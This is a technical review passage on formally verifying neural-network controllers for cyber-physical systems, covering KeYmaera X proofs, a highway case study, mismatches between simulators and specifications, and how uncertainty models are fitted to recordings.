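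The rule works because adding H⁺(G − HΓ) to Γ would make the first equation of the original witness hold exactly. This correction, which the checker never has to compute, raises each row sum by at most ε‖H⁺‖, and the stricter limit allows for that increase.

Two of the conditions are still exact equations, so the program has to compute H⁺ in exact fractions. This only requires solving linear equations, which is much easier than solving a linear program exactly. The program can then repair a rounded β by adding H⁺ times whatever is missing from b − c. The search for the largest S should also stop slightly before any row sum reaches 1, because at exactly 1 even a tiny rounding error makes the check fail.

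All four conditions contain only known numbers, so a checker needs only arithmetic with fractions. This step could therefore avoid the external solvers that KeYmaera X normally trusts. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) name Z3, Mathematica and Wolfram Engine in the competition's report on theorem proving, and say that a verified replacement is under development.

### Two studies without a finished proof

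Hellwig and colleagues tried the method on two plants, each with two state variables and one command. For each, they computed S numerically, computed a Taylor model in KeYmaera X, and then compared the zonotopes in a plot. They note that the relaxed rule could turn this visual check into a formal proof, but they don't report such a proof or any running times.

The first plant is the mass from above with disturbances added:

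x₁′ = x₂ + w₁, x₂′ = u + w₂.

Position, velocity and force must stay between −1 and 1, the disturbances vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and the control step is 0.1 s. The printed polynomials are the exact solution when there are no disturbances, and the remainders grow to about ±10⁻⁷ by the end of the step.

The remainders are far too small to cover the disturbances. In 0.1 s, w₂ can change the velocity by 0.01 m/s, and the two disturbances together can move the mass by 0.0105 m. Both changes are about 100,000 times as large as the remainders. The numerical program included the disturbances when computing S, but the Taylor model omits them. The paper's general definitions have no disturbance term either, although "robust" in the name of these sets refers to disturbances.

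The gap looks repairable with wider remainders of ±0.1101t for the position and ±0.1001t for the velocity. The comparison of rates would then succeed for every disturbance in the range, but the wider enclosure would also have to fit inside S.

The other plant is a model of a jet engine:

x₁′ = −x₂ − 1.5x₁² − 0.5x₁³ + w, x₂′ = u.

Both state variables must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, and the control step is again 0.1. In the printed polynomial, the term that comes from −1.5x₁² wrongly has a plus sign. This alone wouldn't make the proof unsound, because a wide enough remainder can cover a wrong polynomial. The printed remainder for x₁ is wide, from −0.0286 to 0.0276 at the end of the step. The wrong sign could explain almost all of that width, because it causes an error that grows at a rate of 3x₁². Over the starting range of ±0.3, that rate is at most 0.27, while the printed remainder grows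 at about 0.28.

But such a remainder is too wide for the containment proof. Within the permitted range, x₁ can change by at most about 0.028 in one control step, so even if the states at the left edge of S move right as fast as possible, subtracting 0.0286 puts part of their enclosure outside S. No set within the limits could pass the test with the printed numbers. The published figures need correcting before anyone can turn the study into a proof, and a formal containment check would have exposed the problem.

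### What a certified step costs

The competition for nonlinear systems gives an idea of the computation required. KeYmaera X used its Taylor models for the two simplified benchmarks that cover only 0.1 units of time. For the coupled Van der Pol oscillators, its developers also fixed the coupling strength at 1. *ARCH-COMP25 Nonlinear Dynamics*, by Geretti and colleagues, reports the 2025 times.

| Model | Full horizon | Proof steps for 0.1 units | Time, 2025 | Time, 2026 |
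|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Van der Pol | 7 | 54 million | 35 s | 6 s |
| Laub-Loomis, W = 0.1 | 20 | 23 million | 229 s | 13 s |

The number of proof steps was the same in both years. The developers switched the arithmetic solver from Wolfram Engine to Z3, which probably accounts for much of the speedup. They call the proof procedure an "early preview" and say it still needs to be faster.

JuliaReach covers the full horizons in less than a second. If each further 0.1 time units took KeYmaera X as long as the first, it would need 7 minutes for the oscillators and 42 minutes for Laub-Loomis. Later steps could be harder, since the enclosures may grow.

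For a robust control invariant set, however, the proof only has to cover one control step, which is 0.1 units long in both of Hellwig and colleagues' studies. A proof that takes several seconds or even minutes is acceptable if it is needed only once, before the controller runs. It is unclear whether the Taylor models stay tight enough when they start from all of S. In the Laub-Loomis benchmark, each variable starts in an interval only 0.2 wide, whereas the mass in the first study may start almost anywhere within 1 m of the origin.

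If such a proof succeeds, it would suit learned controllers well. The envelope is a zonotope, which has flat faces, so the condition that a network's command lies inside it is linear. Ordinary network verifiers could check this condition without Mosaic's method for handling curved ones. A shield could also test each command while the policy is still learning.

### A proof of the wrong formula

In the competition's traffic benchmark, a car follows a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. In 2025, KeYmaera X took 27 s to prove that, for every possible tracking controller, the steering and acceleration commands stay within their limits, but it did not prove that the car avoids collisions. In 2026, KeYmaera X produced no result because of the bug introduced in the move to Scala 3.

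The final check that Geretti and colleagues describe caught this bug by comparing the proved formula with the user's, symbol by symbol. The kernel could not have caught it, because it only checks that each step follows from the rules, so it accepts a correct proof of a different formula.

Changes outside the kernel can also affect how many proofs succeed. Mitsch and colleagues report that, on a set of 141 problems about differential equations, the number proved with hints fell from 96 in 2025 to 56 in 2026 because the command-line program no longer tries full automation when a user's proof attempt fails. The number proved fully automatically rose from 59 to 85.

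The final comparison only detects differences between the formula that was entered and the formula that was proved. If someone enters a formula that omits the disturbances on the mass, KeYmaera X can prove exactly that formula, and every check will succeed.

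## What does a guarantee assume about the real system?

A proof about a closed loop applies to a real car or robot only if the model covers everything the real system does. The model's equations have to fit the system, and so do its assumptions about the controller's timing, measurement errors and the range of disturbances.

### A highway proof and a simulator that didn't match it

Prebet and colleagues worked on the ABZ 2025 case study, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. The case study came with a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks.

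Their proof covers two cars of length L in a single straight lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within limits. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds. Suppose it drives behind, at position x₁ and speed v₁, and can always brake at a rate of at least b. The front car, at x₂ and v₂, can brake at a rate of at most B. The main safety condition is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

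The condition is that if both cars braked now, they would still be more than L apart when they stopped. The controller has to brake whenever another action could break this condition before its next decision. KeYmaera X took about 15 s to prove that the cars then never collide, however long the trip. A similar proof covers the case where the controlled car is in front.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking power. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 3 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the controlled car needs 150 m to stop and the front car 90 m, so x₁ and x₂ must be more than 60 m + L apart. If b is also 5 m/s², they only need to be more than L apart.

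Prebet and colleagues found several differences between the specification and the simulator:

- **Actions:** In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. For the supplied networks, it lowered a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up.
- **Brakes:** The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulated car always had full braking power.
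- **Traffic:** The simulated front cars rarely braked hard, so the networks had little chance to learn how to respond.
- **Starting states:** The simulator probably sampled only a small part of the permitted starting states.

The proof therefore didn't apply to the supplied networks. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions matched the specification and checked it with N³V, the tool that searches for inputs where a network breaks a proved envelope. They then trained a second network under harsher conditions. The starting state satisfied the invariant in 80% of its training runs, and a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control cycle. To simplify the task, they assumed full braking power for this network.

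N³V found unsafe regions for both. Prebet and colleagues then ran simulations from representative inputs in these regions:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for N³V | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in normal simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network's check covered up to five cars and the first network's covered two, so the second network's higher crash counts don't show that it is worse. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs behind a hard-braking car, so random testing alone would have missed its failures. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 such runs when its own brakes were weak. With a monitor or a shield derived from the proof, the first network had no crashes in the same test.

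Some of the second network's crashes came from the simulator. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the controlled car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator uses Euler's method, which moves the car at its old speed for a whole time step. A car that brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, but 10.5 m when simulated with ten Euler steps per second. With shorter time steps, these false crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

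Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they acknowledge that this isn't always the right choice. For a real car, only measurements can show which is correct.

### Timing

The single pendulum benchmark shows that a guarantee can depend on how often the controller updates. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 s. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools verified this requirement for a controller that acts every 0.05 s. When the controller updated continuously, as immrax assumes, a simulated pendulum with the highest starting angle and velocity did not reach the permitted range by 0.5 s.

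A proof that a controller meets a requirement with continuous updates does not guarantee that it will do so with sampled updates, or vice versa. For example, a plant x′ = u starts at x = 1 with the controller u = −2x. If the controller holds each command for 0.05 s, x shrinks by 10% per step and reaches 0.349 after 0.5 s. With continuous updates, x reaches only 0.368, because the command weakens as soon as x starts to fall. If the requirement is x ≤ 0.36 at 0.5 s, only the sampled loop meets it. With u = −50x, the continuous loop settles quickly, while the sampled loop overshoots by more at every step.

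Real components also add delays. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) found that the hydraulic unit on a brake test bench took 0.14 s to respond to a command. A car at 30 m/s travels about 4 m in that time. The competition's cruise control model has a gradual lag but no such dead time. The highway proof allows reaction times to vary irregularly up to T, but it assumes that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, so a dead time would have to be added to the model separately.

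### What the controller measures

A larger initial set covers sensor error only in the measurement of the starting state. Most sensors have some error in every reading, so the model must also add an error to the controller's input each time. The network then computes u = N(x + e), where e can be any error within the stated bounds, while the plant continues from the true state x.

In the earlier loop x⁺ = x + 0.5u with u = −x, an error of up to 0.1 in each reading has the same effect as an error of 0.1 in the network's enclosure, so the bound on the state never falls below 0.1. Widening only the initial set, from ±1 to ±1.1, would give an incorrect bound of about 0.001 after ten steps.

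*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea on a grid of states. Its program, RoVer-CoRe, works backwards from the unsafe set to find every state from which some sequence of errors and disturbances leads to failure. One test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

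Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator. The aircraft was provably safe from its starting state for error bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. When the bounds covered 99.7%, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but they found other settings that were safe.

The 99.68% applies to the error on a single image, so it is not the probability of a safe trip. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 images had an error outside the bounds would be about 6%. One such error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't cover a trip that contains one.

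RoVer-CoRe's other test case is a lunar rover whose position error grows in the dark until it switches on its lights. For one controller, simulating 10,000 random error sequences from each state on the grid missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. In a simpler test with a single obstacle, the region that the set-based tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. But the rover has only three state variables, and a grid becomes impractical for systems with many more.

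There is no reliable model of how the true state produces a camera image, because the image also depends on light, weather, dirt on the lens and objects that aren't in the plant model. Lin and colleagues avoid needing one by treating the vision system's output as the true state plus a bounded error. This is sound if the bound holds, but their bound comes from simulated images, and fog or a worn runway marking could cause larger errors. The emergency braking study by Akinwande and colleagues instead used a neural network to generate the images. A proof of this kind covers only images that the network can generate.

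### Constant and varying disturbances

A disturbance model must specify a range and whether the disturbance can change over time. An unknown constant is much easier to guard against than a disturbance that varies within the same range.

A mass on a frictionless spring follows x′ = v and v′ = −x + w, where the force w stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The mass starts at rest at x = 0. If w is constant, x never goes beyond ±0.2. But if w always pushes in the direction of motion, each half-swing reaches 0.2 farther than the last, and after ten half-swings the mass is 2 units from the centre.

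JuliaReach's developers replaced the varying disturbances in the competition's traffic benchmark with unknown constants, yet Geretti and colleagues list the result as verified. They did the same for the unicycle controller in the neural network competition. These results don't rule out a failure caused by a disturbance that varies over time, such as a gust that changes direction. The replacement is correct for a quantity that really is constant, such as a car's mass during a trip, and letting that quantity vary in the model would make the enclosure unnecessarily wide.

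### Fitting the uncertainty to recordings

Engineers can choose the ranges from data. *Reachset conformance* means that the model's reachable set contains everything the real system can do. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) gives a version that can be tested on a physical robot. In every recorded test, the measured output must lie in the model's reachable set at every moment. If it doesn't, the model needs larger uncertainty. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) mentions a simple method that enlarges the uncertainty step by step until the reachable sets contain all the measurements.

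Lützow and colleagues use linear programming to find ranges just large enough for a model's reachable sets to contain the recorded data. They recorded eight braking tests at different temperatures, with dry, wet or corroded surfaces, and fitted one model to six of them. The model's reachable sets also contained the other two recordings.

Two successful checks are weak evidence about future braking. If the program fits p ranges to n tests, and the next test comes from the same conditions, the expected probability that the model covers it is at least

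1 − p/(n + 1).

With six ranges and six tests, the formula guarantees only 14%. Guaranteeing 99% with six ranges would require 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are enough only to demonstrate the method. All eight used the same commanded pressure, so the formula doesn't cover other commands.

After the pressure controller's gain was doubled, the old model failed to cover part of the next recording. Enlarging the ranges covered it, but a statistical guarantee for the changed system would need many new tests. The method lets engineers test components separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of components combine into a conformant model of the whole system, including feedback loops. The combined model is usually wider than one fitted to the whole system.

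Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how many recordings are needed to support a stronger statement. For a pendulum model with five fitted ranges, 500 recordings are enough to show, with a confidence above 99.9999%, that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Showing at least 98% coverage takes about 1,160 recordings.

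They also distinguish two requirements on the output. Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, while *trace conformance* requires the model to be able to produce the entire recorded sequence. In their pendulum test, models fitted for reachset conformance covered 99% of new runs moment by moment but could reproduce none of the complete sequences. Reachset conformance is enough to prove that a system avoids an unsafe set, but a requirement about the order of events, such as "after every alarm, the speed falls", generally needs trace conformance. *Simulation conformance* also requires the model to reproduce the measured states.

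These guarantees hold only if the recordings were made under the conditions in which the system will later operate. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, because a retrained policy can issue commands and bring the plant into states that the old recordings rarely contain.

### Monitors

ModelPlex's check on the plant's motion can detect when the real system stops matching the model. But in the highway study, the simulator deviated from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speed range because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside it.

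The shielded car did not crash in the tests, but the relaxed check provides only part of the proof's protection. It can accept a movement that contradicts the equations, as long as the car ends up in a permitted state.

Even a strict monitor can detect a deviation only after it has begun. Suppose a car at 20 m/s starts braking 42 m from an obstacle, because its model assumes a braking rate of 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 40 m. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m. The monitor can detect the weak braking almost at once, but by then the car can no longer stop in time.

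### Learning with several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses the case where designers don't know which model is right. A learner can keep several models and take only actions that are safe under every model it hasn't yet ruled out.

For example, a car might be on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², or on ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop on the dry road and 100 m on ice. It has to keep the longer distance until a measurement rules out ice. If it brakes gently and measures a deceleration of 4 m/s², it can't be on ice, so it can follow more closely. Unlike a single-model monitor, this approach leaves room for the worse case before the car has observed it.

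The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is correct. If the brakes can deliver only 1.5 m/s², neither model is right, and even 100 m is too short. The learner must also never discard the correct model. It could do so if a sensor error makes the braking look stronger than it is, or if the car starts on dry road and reaches ice later. If the candidates differ too much, there may be no action that is safe under all of them.
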